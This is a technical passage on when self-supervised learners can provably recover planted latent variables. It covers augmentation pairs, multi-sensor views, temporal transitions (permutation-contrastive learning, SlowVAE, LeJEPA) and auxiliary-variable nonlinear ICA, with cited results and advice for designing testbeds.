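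If the shifts always affect two latents together, such as both coordinates of a ball, the learner can separate the balls, but the two coordinates of each ball remain linearly mixed. The learner can separate the coordinates if the groups of latents that shift together overlap. For example, some shifts might move both coordinates of the first ball, while others move the horizontal coordinates of the first and second balls. The first ball's horizontal coordinate is the only latent in both groups, so the learner can isolate it.

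Ahuja and colleagues tested this on pictures of two to four balls. Moving one coordinate at a time gave an MCC of at least 0.97. Moving two coordinates together gave 0.71 to 0.87 when there were as many groups of coordinates as latents, and 0.86 to 0.93 when every possible group of two was used. In simulations with 20 independent uniform latents, applying every single-latent shift to each sample gave an MCC of 0.99, and applying one random shift per sample gave 0.82. A testbed designer can render each scene as often as needed, and so can apply every shift to it.

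These shifts leave the other latents alone, unlike the interventions on causally connected latents that Brehmer and colleagues studied at about the same time.

### Making copies that keep the content

Much of self-supervised learning uses pairs in which certain latents never change. The training program crops or recolours a photograph twice and trains a network to give both copies similar representations. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) models the cropping and recolouring as a change to the latents. A scene has content latents c and style latents s, and the copy keeps the same content but gets new values for a random subset of the style latents. The content latents may depend on one another, and content may influence style.

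The learner knows the number of content latents, n, and trains an encoder g with n outputs between 0 and 1 to minimise

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x̃ are the two copies and H is the entropy, which is largest when the outputs are spread evenly over all possible values. The squared distance is zero only if the outputs ignore everything that changes between copies, so they can't depend on style. On its own, that would also allow an encoder that gives every picture the same output. The entropy term rules this out and forces the encoder to keep all n dimensions of the content. The result is block recovery: g(x) is an invertible function of c. Contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of matching pictures together and pushes those of unrelated pictures apart, approximates this objective when it has many unrelated pictures to compare.

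The theorem requires that the mixing function and its inverse be smooth, and that every style latent have some chance of changing. It can't separate the content latents from one another, because the two copies still agree when their content is scrambled in the same way.

In simulations with five content and five style latents, von Kügelgen and colleagues predicted content from the representation with an R² of at least 0.98. The R² for style was 0.07 or less when the latents were independent, but reached 0.80 when content influenced style. The higher R² does not necessarily mean that the encoder kept style, because content alone then predicts much of it. An encoder with too few outputs keeps only part of the content, while one with too many also encodes style, which raises the entropy.

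They then built Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered scenes with seven classes of object and known positions, rotations and colours. For some pairs they changed the latents and rendered the scene again, and for others they edited the finished image. The table gives accuracy for the object's class, where random guessing would score 0.14, and R² for the other latents.

| How the two views differed | Class | Spotlight position | Background colour | Object rotation |
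|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colours, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Colours distorted in the image | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| New positions, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Small crops of the image | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and distorted colours | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The encoders reliably dropped the latents that the views changed, but they didn't keep all of the content, meaning the latents that stayed the same. When only the colours changed, rotation was content, yet its R² was just 0.30. When only the positions changed, the spotlight's colour was content, and its R² was 0.00. The theorem guarantees that the representation holds all of the content and nothing else, but these experiments support only the claim that it holds nothing else.

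Making views by editing the image lost further information about the latents. Two small crops of one picture usually have the same background colour, so an encoder can match them by colour alone, and the encoder trained on such crops learned nothing about the object's class. Rotating the image also moved the object, which changed latents the designer might have meant to keep. A testbed should therefore make its views by changing the latents and rendering a new image.

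### Observing one scene through different sensors

The pairs so far all use one mixing function. A camera and a microphone have different mixing functions, and the learner has to invert each separately. In *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) proved that two such views can be enough for componentwise recovery. In their setting, the latents are independent, both sensors respond to all of them, and at least one sensor receives a noisy version of each latent. The learner trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of observations from mismatched ones, using a network whose structure keeps the learned variables separate.

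Some noise is necessary because, if both views were exact functions of the same latents, the learner could replace z₁ and z₂ with the rotated variables in both views and fit the data equally well. The type of noise matters too. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normals and one view adds independent normal noise of equal size to each, the rotated variables still fit, because rotation doesn't change the distribution of the latents or the noise. The theorem therefore requires "sufficiently distinct views", which means the distribution of the noisy copy must vary richly enough with the true value. Normal noise of a fixed size doesn't satisfy this condition when there are two or more latents, whatever their distribution.

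The learner recovers the latents themselves if one of the two views is free of noise, but only each view's noisy version of them if both are noisy. Gresele and colleagues show that averaging can remove the noise as the number of noisy views grows, provided that the noise is additive and meets some further conditions.

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extends the content theorem to sensors that each have latents of their own, such as the phrasing of a caption or the lighting in a photograph. Two encoders, one per sensor, recover the shared content as a block, even if the content latents depend on one another.

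Daunhawer and colleagues ran a test that paired rendered scenes with captions. Both gave the object's shape and rough position, but they shared colour only loosely, because the caption took its colour names from a randomly chosen palette. The encoders kept shape and position as long as they had at least three or four outputs, and mostly dropped the details found only in the image. With more outputs, they also kept some information about colour. But from their outputs, a classifier could still identify the caption's phrasing, out of five options, 48% to 80% of the time. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to the phrasing being discrete, which the theorem doesn't allow.

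### Working out what overlapping views recover

With more than two views, different groups of views share different latents. In Yao and colleagues' setup, each view applies its own smooth invertible mixing function to its own subset of the latents, and the latents may depend on one another. They proved that the learner can recover, as a block, the latents shared by any group of two or more views.

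One way to recover the latents shared by each group of views is to train a separate set of encoders for each group, but four views form 11 groups of two or more. Yao and colleagues therefore also proved a version of their result with one encoder per view. For each group, the learner selects some of each encoder's outputs and requires them to agree across the group. Training favours the largest possible selections, so in theory the number of latents each group shares doesn't have to be specified. In practice this is difficult to optimise, and in their main experiment with images and captions they specified which latents were shared. A single training run in that experiment reproduced both the image-pair results of von Kügelgen and colleagues and the image-caption results of Daunhawer and colleagues.

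In a testbed with five latents and three views, view A could depend on latents 1, 2 and 3, view B on 2, 3 and 4, and view C on 3, 4 and 5.

| Views | Latents in common | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2, 3 | 2 and 3 as a block |
| B and C | 3, 4 | 3 and 4 as a block |
| A and C | 3 | 3 on its own |
| A, B and C | 3 | 3 on its own |

Latent 3 is isolated. Latents 2 and 4 appear only in blocks that also contain latent 3, so the learner may return them mixed with latent 3. No two views share latent 1 or latent 5, so agreement between views gives no information about either.

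The designer doesn't need to list every group of views to check whether a latent can be isolated. The learner can isolate a latent if at least two views depend on it and no other latent is common to all of those views. Latent 2 fails this test because only views A and B depend on it, and both also depend on latent 3. Adding a fourth view that depends on latents 1 and 2 would fix this, because it would share only latent 2 with view B.

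Independence can also split a block. Suppose latents 2 and 3 are independent. The learner has already recovered latent 3, so it can look for a second variable that is independent of latent 3 and determines the whole block together with it. For any fixed value of latent 3, this second variable must be an increasing or decreasing function of latent 2, and its distribution must be the same for every value of latent 3. Only one increasing function and one decreasing function turn a given distribution into another, so the second variable depends on latent 2 alone. In the same way, the learner can recover latent 4 if it is independent of latent 3, latent 1 if it is independent of latents 2 and 3 jointly, and latent 5 if it is independent of latents 3 and 4 jointly.

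If latents 2 and 3 are standard normals with a correlation of 0.8, the same procedure returns z₂ − 0.8z₃, the part of latent 2 that latent 3 doesn't predict, or a stretched version of it, instead of the latent 2 that the designer planted.

Yao and colleagues state the independence rule for leftover groups of any size, but it can fail when two or more latents are left over. Suppose two leftover latents are standard normals, independent of each other and of latent 3. Rotating them by an angle that depends on latent 3 gives two new variables that are statistically independent of latent 3, even though their values are computed partly from it. These variables fit every view as well as the original latents do. A designer who relies on independence should therefore arrange the views so that each step leaves only one latent to recover.

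All these results need observations of the same scene. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes a related result that achieves componentwise recovery from unpaired observations that each reflect only some of the latents, but only for linear mixing functions. Researchers are still working on partly shared latents, for example in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026).

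### Latents that move together and views that lose information

If a disc's size and brightness always change in the same pairs of observations, the learner can recover the two as a block but can't separate them, because any invertible mixing of the two fits the data equally well. More pairs of the same kind won't help, so the designer has to add some in which only one of them changes.

A fixed relation between the changes in style latents is worse. Suppose size and brightness are both meant to be style, but whenever one rises the other falls by the same amount. Their sum then never changes between views, so the learner will treat it as content. The content theorem rules this out by requiring that the style latents that change together can reach every combination of values in some region around their starting point. Image edits can break this requirement because, as von Kügelgen and colleagues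 point out, they tend to change several latents in a correlated way. In a testbed, the designer can check the sampler by plotting the changes in each pair of style latents. If the points fall on a line or a curve, some combination of the latents stays fixed.

Views can also lose information. The block-recovery theorems of Daunhawer and colleagues and Yao and colleagues assume that a view determines all the latents it responds to. Suppose a photograph shows the disc's exact position but the caption contains only the word "left" or "right". The two views then share one bit about the position, and an encoder that must produce the same output from both can keep only that bit. If the designer listed the exact position as content, the learner will score badly even though it recovered everything the views share.

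Occlusion has a similar effect, but only in some pairs. If another object hides the disc in one of two photographs, the disc's position is the same in both scenes but visible in only one photograph. An encoder then can't give matching outputs for the position in every pair, so the guarantee no longer applies exactly. To detect this, the designer can train a supervised encoder on each view separately to predict the latents. If it can't predict a latent from a view, the designer should remove that latent from the view's row in the overlap table, or render the scenes again so that the latent is visible. This check is easy in a simulation, where the true latents are known, but they may be known less exactly with physical equipment such as an optical bench.

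## Using transitions over time

Neighbouring frames of a video also form pairs, but almost everything moves a little between frames, whereas the pairs used to train Ada-GVAE keep some latents exactly fixed. The learner therefore has to use the distribution of the changes, because it can't rely on some variables staying the same. Whether this helps depends on the shape of that distribution.

### Why the shape of a step matters

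Suppose the disc moves one unit to the right between two frames and keeps its brightness. This step is (1, 0) in the planted latents (z₁, z₂) and (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated variables (u₁, u₂). Its straight-line length is 1 in both, but the sum of the absolute values of its entries is 1 in the planted latents and 1.41 in the rotated variables. If most steps change one latent and barely change the others, a learner can find the planted latents by finding the axes that minimize this sum across steps.

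Now suppose both latents take independent normal steps of equal variance. The cloud of steps is then round, like the cloud of normal latents, so the steps don't reveal the axes.

The signal can also be weak. If each latent takes independent steps from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, the average absolute step length is only 6% greater when measured along the 45-degree axes than along the true ones. The difference is 41% if each step changes only one latent. A designer can calculate this percentage from the sampler before training anything.

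### Telling real sequences from shuffled ones

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2017), in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, gave the first general proof that dependence over time can identify latents after nonlinear mixing. Their latents are independent of one another, and each is a stationary process, meaning that its statistics stay the same over time. Their method, permutation-contrastive learning, has three steps:

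1. Collect real pairs of neighbouring observations.
2. Make false pairs by shuffling the observations in time.
3. Train a classifier to tell real pairs from false ones. The classifier applies one encoder to both observations, compares the learned variables one at a time, and adds up the results.

The best possible classifier computes the log of the ratio between a pair's probability among neighbours and its probability among unrelated observations. The mixing function cancels out of this ratio because it affects both probabilities equally. The log ratio is then a sum with one term per latent, which the learner has to reproduce from its own variables. If the dependence over time is strong enough and sufficiently unlike that of a Gaussian process, only the planted latents, possibly stretched, can reproduce this sum, so recovery is componentwise.

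Gaussian latents show what goes wrong otherwise. If every latent has the same correlation ρ between one step and the next, the sum is

constant + [2ρ z·z′ − ρ²(‖z‖² + ‖z′‖²)] / (2(1 − ρ²)),

where z and z′ are the latents in the two observations and z·z′ = z₁z′₁ + z₂z′₂ + … . Rotating both observations' latents changes neither z·z′ nor the lengths, so the rotated variables reproduce the sum equally well. In this case, the method undoes only the nonlinear part of the mixing. Stretching each Gaussian latent doesn't help, because the learner could undo the stretching, rotate, and stretch again.

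If the correlations differ between latents, the sum does change under rotation. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) notes that the method can then separate Gaussian latents under the same conditions as an earlier method by Sprekeler and colleagues, which relies on the latents changing at different speeds. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) later weakened the 2017 conditions for non-Gaussian latents and corrected the definition of the Gaussian-like processes that those conditions exclude.

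Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* that the 2017 conditions also exclude Laplace steps. Hyvärinen and Morioka still had reasonable results with such steps in a simulation of 20 latents. When Klindt, Schott and colleagues repeated the simulation, the MCC of permutation-contrastive learning fell from 0.998 with one layer of mixing to 0.902 with five. For a model that fitted the Laplace steps directly, it fell from 0.997 to 0.975.

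Time-contrastive learning, introduced in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016), uses time as a label by training a classifier to predict which segment of the series each observation came from.

### Sparse steps in natural video

Klindt, Schott and colleagues measured more than 300,000 steps of real object outlines in YouTube and street videos, recording each outline's horizontal position, vertical position and area. They fitted a distribution to the steps, with the density of a step Δ proportional to exp(−λ|Δ|^α). This is the normal distribution when α = 2 and the Laplace distribution when α = 1. A smaller α makes both very small steps and large jumps more likely. The fitted values of α lay between 0.44 and 0.69, so the steps were even sparser than Laplace steps. The steps in position and area are not independent, because they are measured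 in the flat image, where an approaching object can shift and grow at the same time.

Their theorem assumes independent latents that are standard normal in the first frame and then take steps with some α below 2. A model that knows α and λ and matches the distribution of pairs perfectly recovers the latents up to order and sign, with no stretching. The proof considers the map h between planted and learned latents:

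1. Both sets of latents follow the same distribution, so h leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged.
2. If nothing moves between the frames, the density of a pair depends only on the latents' straight-line distance from the origin. So h preserves this distance.
3. It follows that h also preserves the sum |Δ₁|^α + |Δ₂|^α + … for every step.
4. A theorem about distance-preserving maps then implies that h is linear. Because of step 2, it must be a rotation or reflection.
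5. A step of 1 along one axis has a straight-line length of 1 and a sum of 1, and h must preserve both. When α is below 2, only steps along an axis satisfy both requirements, so h can only reorder the axes or flip their signs.

With α = 2, the two requirements in step 5 are the same, and every rotation passes.

SlowVAE, built on this theorem, is a variational autoencoder with a Laplace prior on the steps between frames. The researchers used α = 1 instead of the measured values because it simplifies the calculation and still favours the true axes. They compared SlowVAE with permutation-contrastive learning (PCL) and Ada-GVAE on three datasets. KITTI Masks contains real outlines of pedestrians. Natural Sprites contains rendered shapes that move and grow by amounts measured in the YouTube videos. dSprites contains simple white shapes and is a standard dataset, used here with Laplace steps. The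 table gives MCC, calculated from rank correlations.

| Data | PCL | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI Masks, frames 0.05 s apart on average | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| KITTI Masks, frames 0.15 s apart on average | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Natural Sprites, continuous latents | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| dSprites with Laplace steps | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

SlowVAE had a clear lead only on the KITTI Masks pairs with the longer gap, and lengthening the gap further eventually stopped helping. SlowVAE had no advantage on Natural Sprites. The researchers suggest this is because MCC handles the shape and orientation latents poorly, since shapes have no natural order and angles wrap around. Another likely reason is that shape and orientation never change within a Natural Sprites pair, and transitions can't separate two latents that both stay constant.

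The researchers also replaced the model's Laplace steps with a normal distribution centred on the previous frame's estimate, and tried six strengths of this penalty. The best MCC fell from 0.70 to 0.52 on dSprites and from 0.49 to 0.35 on Natural Sprites. But on KITTI Masks with the longer gap, the best setting reached 0.78, almost the same as SlowVAE's 0.80. The sparse steps clearly helped with rendered shapes, but the 0.80 on KITTI Masks, the highest score in the table, is weak evidence for them.

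### Sparse influence between latents

Steps can also reveal the latents if some latents influence others over time. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle et al., 2022) describes these influences as a graph, with an arrow from latent i to latent j if the value of i at one time step affects the distribution of j at the next. The latents at each step must be independent of one another given the previous step. The learner has to fit the data with as few arrows as possible.

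Componentwise recovery requires a condition on this graph. For a given latent i, the designer writes down two groups of sets:

- for every latent that i influences, the set of latents that influence it;
- for every latent that influences i, the set of latents that it influences.

Latent i belongs to all of these sets. The graph passes if, for every i, no other latent belongs to all of them.

Suppose a lamp lights the right side of the scene, so the disc's position influences its brightness at the next step. Each latent also influences its own next value, which makes three arrows in total. Only position influences position, so no other latent can be in all of position's sets. Both latents influence brightness, but brightness influences only itself, so no other latent can be in all of brightness's sets. The graph passes because each latent is the only one in all of its own sets.

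If a further rule makes bright discs drift to the left, the graph has four arrows. Every set then contains both latents, so the graph fails the condition. The rotated variables also need at most four arrows, so a preference for few arrows no longer favours the planted latents.

A graph that passes is still not enough. Suppose the latents follow

z₁′ = 0.9z₁ + noise,
z₂′ = 0.4z₁ + 0.5z₂ + noise,

with independent normal noise of equal variance. This is the three-arrow graph that passed. But in the rotated variables the same process is

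u₁′ = 0.9u₁ + 0.4u₂ + noise,
u₂′ = 0.5u₂ + noise,

which also has three arrows and independent noise. The learner has no reason to prefer the planted latents. The theorem avoids this case by requiring the strengths of the influences to vary sufficiently with the state, roughly so that each arrow can become stronger or weaker independently of the others. In a linear process the strengths are constant. A testbed that relies on sparse influence therefore needs nonlinear transitions, for example a lamp whose effect on brightness is strong near the right edge and weak elsewhere.

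The 2022 theorem also restricts the transitions to a particular family of distributions. A sequel, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024), removes this restriction and shows what the learner recovers when the graph doesn't meet the earlier theorem's condition. For example, if the scene with four arrows also has a size latent that influences only itself, the learner can separate size but may return position and brightness mixed together. Both papers allow arrows from recorded actions to latents.

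### How LeJEPA recovers Gaussian latents

The theorem by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero gives up on finding the axes and shows that linear recovery is possible even with round, normal steps. There are N independent latents, and the second view follows

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is independent standard normal noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. Each view on its own has standard normal latents.

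LeJEPA trains an encoder, and h is again the map from planted to learned latents. The objective is to minimise

E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) being standard normal in N dimensions.

Each learned variable has variance 1, so the expected squared distance equals 2N minus twice the sum of each variable's correlation between the two views. Minimizing this distance therefore means finding N uncorrelated variables whose values persist as much as possible from one view to the next.

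Nonlinear functions of the latents persist less. Given z, the second view z′ has mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ², so the expected value of z′² − 1 is ρ²(z² − 1). If ρ is 0.9, the latent itself has a correlation of 0.9 between views, but its square has a correlation of only 0.81. More generally, any function of Gaussian latents with finite variance splits into uncorrelated parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, built from the Hermite polynomials. The degree-k part has a correlation of ρ to the power k. If w_k is the share of a learned variable's variance that has degree k, the variable's correlation between views is

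w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ.

The shares add up to 1, so the correlation reaches ρ only if w₁ = 1, which means the variable is linear. A variable that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic reaches only 0.882 when ρ is 0.9. All the learned variables are therefore linear at the optimum. They are also uncorrelated and have variance 1, so h is a rotation or reflection. The learned variables also follow the same transition rule as the planted ones.

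One of the experiments shows why the pairs are necessary. The mixing function rotated each point by an angle that grew with its distance from the origin, which turned the latents into a spiral but left their distribution normal. An encoder that copied the observations would therefore fully satisfy the normality constraint, and only the distance between views would penalise it.

### Why only Gaussian latents give this guarantee

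Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero also proved a converse for a wider class of worlds, where the latents are independent, both views have the same distribution, and the second view is a function of the first plus noise that doesn't depend on the state. If all of LeJEPA's best solutions are linear under the weaker constraint that the learned variables are uncorrelated with variance 1, then the latents must be Gaussian. The proofs of both directions have been checked in Lean.

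The argument treats each latent as a diffusion, a process that drifts and receives random noise of constant strength K. For a latent with density p, the function φ whose values persist longest satisfies

(1/p)(K p φ′)′ = −λφ,

where the primes are derivatives and λ is the rate at which the correlation decays. This φ always rises or always falls, so it is a stretched version of the latent. For linear recovery it has to be a straight line, φ(z) = az + b. Substituting this gives

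K(log p)′ = −λ(z + b/a).

The slope of log p is then linear in z, so log p is a downward-opening parabola and p is a normal density.

The converse is about exact recovery, and the departure from it can be small. For example, a latent that diffuses between walls at −1 and 1 has a uniform distribution. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes an unbounded range, but the same calculation applies. The most persistent function is sin(πz/2), which flattens near the walls but still has a linear R² of 0.986 with the latent. A test of the converse therefore has to measure the curvature directly, because R² can be high even when the function is curved.

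Gaussian latents also don't guarantee recovery without the right transitions. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero describe a rule that flips a latent's sign whenever its value is between −1 and 1 and then applies the usual step. The latent stays Gaussian, but the recovery theorem no longer applies.

### How far an imperfect solution can be from the latents

In training, the encoder only approaches the optimum. Let δ be the gap between its alignment loss and the best value for a linear map with the same total variance, and let ε measure how far the covariance matrix of its outputs is from the identity. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove that some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

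E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

If ρ is 0.9, δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.05, the bound is about 0.07 in total over all the latents. If ρ is 0.99, the same δ and ε give a bound of 0.81, because linear and quadratic functions are hard to tell apart when the views are nearly identical. However, a designer can't tell from the bound which ρ will work best, because the δ that training reaches also depends on ρ.

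In a test on images of a simulated two-joint robot arm, recovery improved as the views became more alike. The researchers drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process that the theorem assumes. R² for predicting the angles from the representation rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.86 at ρ = 0.5, and levelled off at 0.95 once ρ reached 0.9.

They also trained encoders on the movements of an arm controlled by a reinforcement learning policy. These movements break several of the assumptions, since the angles are not Gaussian and the two joints move at different speeds. With views eight frames apart, which worked best, a linear regression from the representation predicted the two angles with R² of 0.80 and 0.78, but a regression from the angles predicted the representation with an R² of only 0.50. So the representation contained much of the information about the angles, but a large part of the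 representation was not linear in them. An ordinary linear probe would have missed this because it only tests how well the representation predicts the angles.

LeJEPA's regulariser kept R² above 0.999 in simulations with up to 2,048 latents. At 4,096, the largest number tested, R² fell to 0.66, but increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 brought it back to 0.999. A linear regression on the raw observations already had an R² of 0.73 to 0.78. InfoNCE, a common contrastive objective, stayed below this baseline in every simulation with 64 or more latents, which the researchers attribute to a fixed setting in that objective. They also matched the encoder's architecture to the mixing function, so these scores show that training can find the solution with a well-suited encoder, but not how a general-purpose network would do.

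The researchers varied the shape of the latents' distribution from heavy-tailed to uniform. For all three objectives they tested, linear recovery was best when the distribution was Gaussian, in line with the converse.

### Latents that change at different speeds

The theorem assumes the same ρ for every latent. Suppose the disc's position has a correlation of 0.95 between views and its brightness has a correlation of 0.85. The square of the position then has a correlation of 0.95², about 0.90, which is higher than the brightness's. An encoder with two outputs that only have to be uncorrelated with variance 1 will therefore return the position and its square, and drop the brightness. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero saw this substitution in their experiments. To avoid it, the designer has to make the smallest correlation larger than the square of the largest.

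If the speeds differ by less than this, LeJEPA still recovers the latents only up to a rotation, because rotating the outputs doesn't change the sum of their correlations. But a learner that extracts the latents one at a time can use the difference in speed. The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ each have a correlation between views of (ρ₁ + ρ₂)/2, so the slowest variable is the slower planted latent rather than a mixture. Sprekeler and colleagues used this to recover individual latents, although errors accumulate as the method moves from one latent to the next. A designer who wants transitions to reveal nothing about the axes must therefore give all the latents normal steps and the same speed.

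### Why SlowVAE and LeJEPA don't contradict each other

SlowVAE's theorem requires the latents' steps between frames to be non-Gaussian, while LeJEPA's guarantee holds only if the latents themselves are Gaussian. SlowVAE's latents are also Gaussian in the first frame, and only their steps have to be sparse.

The two learners also differ in what they can recover. LeJEPA measures a step by its squared straight-line length, which rotation doesn't change, so it couldn't find the axes even if the steps were sparse. SlowVAE can find them from sparse steps because it fits the steps' full distribution. The converse shows that no other latents in the class it covers guarantee linear recovery with LeJEPA's objective, but it doesn't apply to learners with a different objective. SlowVAE's world is also outside that class, because adding an independent step to a standard normal latent increases its variance,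 so the two views have different distributions.

If the latents are standard normal in both views and the second view is ρz plus independent noise, the noise must also be normal. The steps then have the same distribution in every direction, so rotating the latents doesn't change the steps' expected absolute length. This means we can't get both guarantees at once by using LeJEPA to undo the nonlinear mixing and then choosing the rotation that makes the steps shortest. A testbed therefore needs separate settings for the two theorems, one with normal steps to test linear recovery and one with sparse steps to test componentwise recovery.

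### Latents arranged in layers

The latents so far have all been on one level, but theories of abstraction involve variables at several levels, such as the season, the month's weather and the day's temperature. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning*, study latents arranged in L layers. Each layer depends on its own previous state and on the layer above, with fresh noise at every layer, and only the lowest layer produces the observation.

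A single observation can't determine the upper layers, because the noise hides them. Li and colleagues therefore use 2L + 1 adjacent observations, the present one and L on each side of it, which makes seven for three layers. Given the present state of all the layers, the past, present and future observations are independent, so they act as three separate measurements of that state. Each observation has as many dimensions as one layer, so it takes L observations on each side to match the dimensions of the whole state.

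The first theorem recovers all the layers together as a block. A second theorem separates the layers, using the fact that a layer's previous state affects the layer below only through other latents. This second theorem requires the transitions to vary sufficiently with earlier states. Known results on single layers then separate the latents within each layer.

However, one of the first theorem's assumptions conflicts with this set-up. It requires any two different states of the layers to give the present observation different distributions, but here the observation depends only on the lowest layer, so two states that differ only in the season give it the same distribution. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't apply to any environment of this form with two or more layers. A designer can satisfy the assumption by letting every layer affect the observation directly, but this changes the environment,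 and the steps that separate the layers would need a new proof. Until there is one, the designer should treat 2L + 1 as a starting point for the length of the learner's window and also test shorter and longer windows.

Even if a theorem of this kind is valid, the top layer need not be a natural latent. The state of all the layers mediates between past and future observations, but it need not be redundant, because Li and colleagues assume only that different distributions over the state lead to different distributions of future observations. For example, three days of temperatures can change the odds of spring versus autumn without determining the season. The designer can plant a season that is close to a natural latent by making it change rarely and giving the learner enough past and future days to determine it almost with certainty from either set.

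## Using labels, environments and recorded actions

A few days of temperatures may not be enough to tell the season, but weather records usually include a date. The date is an auxiliary variable, which means that the distribution of the planted latents depends on it but it isn't one of them. Class labels, environment numbers and recorded actions can serve the same purpose. In the basic version of the method, the learner sees a label with each observation and looks for variables that are independent of one another among observations with the same label, whichever label that is.

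### What a change of variance exposes

In the day and night example, the disc's position and brightness had variances of (1, 1) by day and (4, 1) by night. Rotating these variables by 45° gave them night variances of 2.5 each and a covariance of 1.5, which revealed the rotation. Smaller rotations are harder to detect because they produce less covariance, only 0.51 at 10°. With night variances of (4, 4), the covariance is zero at every angle, so no rotation can be detected.

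A change in the mean doesn't reveal a rotation either. If the average position is 0 by day and 3 at night, and both variances stay at 1, the rotated variables have means of 2.12 at night and are still independent.

Changing the spread of one latent also doesn't rule out every nonlinear alternative. Suppose the designer plants the total light from two lamps, T, and the left lamp's share of it, S. T follows a gamma distribution with shape 2, S is uniform between 0 and 1, and the two are independent. The environments differ only in the scale of T. The light from each lamp, TS and T(1 − S), gives an alternative pair of variables. By a standard gamma property, these are independent exponential variables in every environment. A learner constrained only by independence can therefore recover the light from each lamp instead of T and S, however many such environments it is given. The light from each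 lamp is arguably the more natural description, but it isn't what the designer planted. The ambiguity remains because the distribution of S never changes.

### Predicting the segment of a time series

Hyvärinen and Morioka turned changes of this kind into a training task in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. Time-contrastive learning works as follows:

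1. Cut the series into segments and label each observation with the number of its segment.
2. Train a network to predict this number. The network computes n features, one per latent, and its last layer takes weighted sums of them.
3. Discard the last layer and apply linear ICA to the features.

The latents must be independent within each segment. In the simplest version of the theorem, the log-density of latent i in segment τ is λᵢ(τ)q(zᵢ) plus a constant. For a normal latent with mean 0 and a variance that changes between segments, q(z) is −z²/2 and λ is 1 divided by the variance.

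The best possible classifier computes the log ratio between an observation's density in segment τ and its density in segment 1. As in permutation-contrastive learning, the mixing function cancels out, which leaves

Σᵢ (λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)) q(zᵢ) + constant.

For the environments with variances (1, 1) and (4, 1), the log-density ratio of the second to the first is ⅜z₁² plus a constant. Comparing a third environment with variances (1, 4) to the first gives ⅜z₂² plus a constant. The network's features have to reproduce both expressions, so they must be an invertible linear mixture of z₁² and z₂², which linear ICA can separate. With only (1, 1) and (4, 4), the classifier learns only the sum z₁² + z₂², so the latents can't be separated. In general, n latents require at least n + 1 environments, because the comparisons with the first environment must give n linearly independent combinations.

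The squares don't contain the signs of the latents. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that the signs can be restored in principle, because the surface on which a latent is zero divides the observations into two halves. They warn that this may be very difficult in practice.

A designer should run the linear ICA step within a single segment, because latents that are independent in every segment can be dependent in the pooled data. For example, if the three environments above contribute equal numbers of pictures, z₁² and z₂² have a covariance of −1 overall.

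In simulations with 20 Laplace latents, time-contrastive learning recovered the latents reasonably well after nonlinear mixing, while a linear method, a kernel method and an autoencoder failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened with more layers of mixing.

### Why general latents need 2n + 1 labels

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner extended the idea to any auxiliary variable u, such as a time index, a class label or the previous observation, in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*. The central assumption is that the latents are independent given u. The learner again trains a classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, but each pair now consists of an observation and its value of u. The classifier's output must be a sum of terms, each containing one learned variable and u.

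The number of labels needed comes from the proof. Let ℓᵢ be the log-density of latent zᵢ given the label, with first and second derivatives ℓᵢ′ and ℓᵢ″.

1. At the optimum, the classifier's sum equals ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ minus a term that doesn't depend on the label.
2. Differentiate both sides with respect to two different learned variables, ẑⱼ and ẑₖ. The classifier's side becomes zero, because none of its terms contains both.
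3. On the other side, each latent contributes ℓᵢ″ × (∂zᵢ/∂ẑⱼ)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑₖ) + ℓᵢ′ × ∂²zᵢ/∂ẑⱼ∂ẑₖ. The total must equal a quantity that is the same for every label.
4. Subtract the equation for one reference label, which removes that quantity. This leaves 2n unknowns, namely a product of slopes and a mixed derivative for each latent.
5. Another 2n labels give 2n equations. If the equations are linearly independent, all the unknowns are zero. A zero product means that zᵢ can't depend on both ẑⱼ and ẑₖ, so each latent depends on only one learned variable.

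The reference label and the other 2n labels make 2n + 1 in total. The variability condition is the requirement in step 5 that the equations be linearly independent for all values of the latents. The lamps fail this condition because the label never changes the density of S, so the two unknowns for S drop out of the equations.

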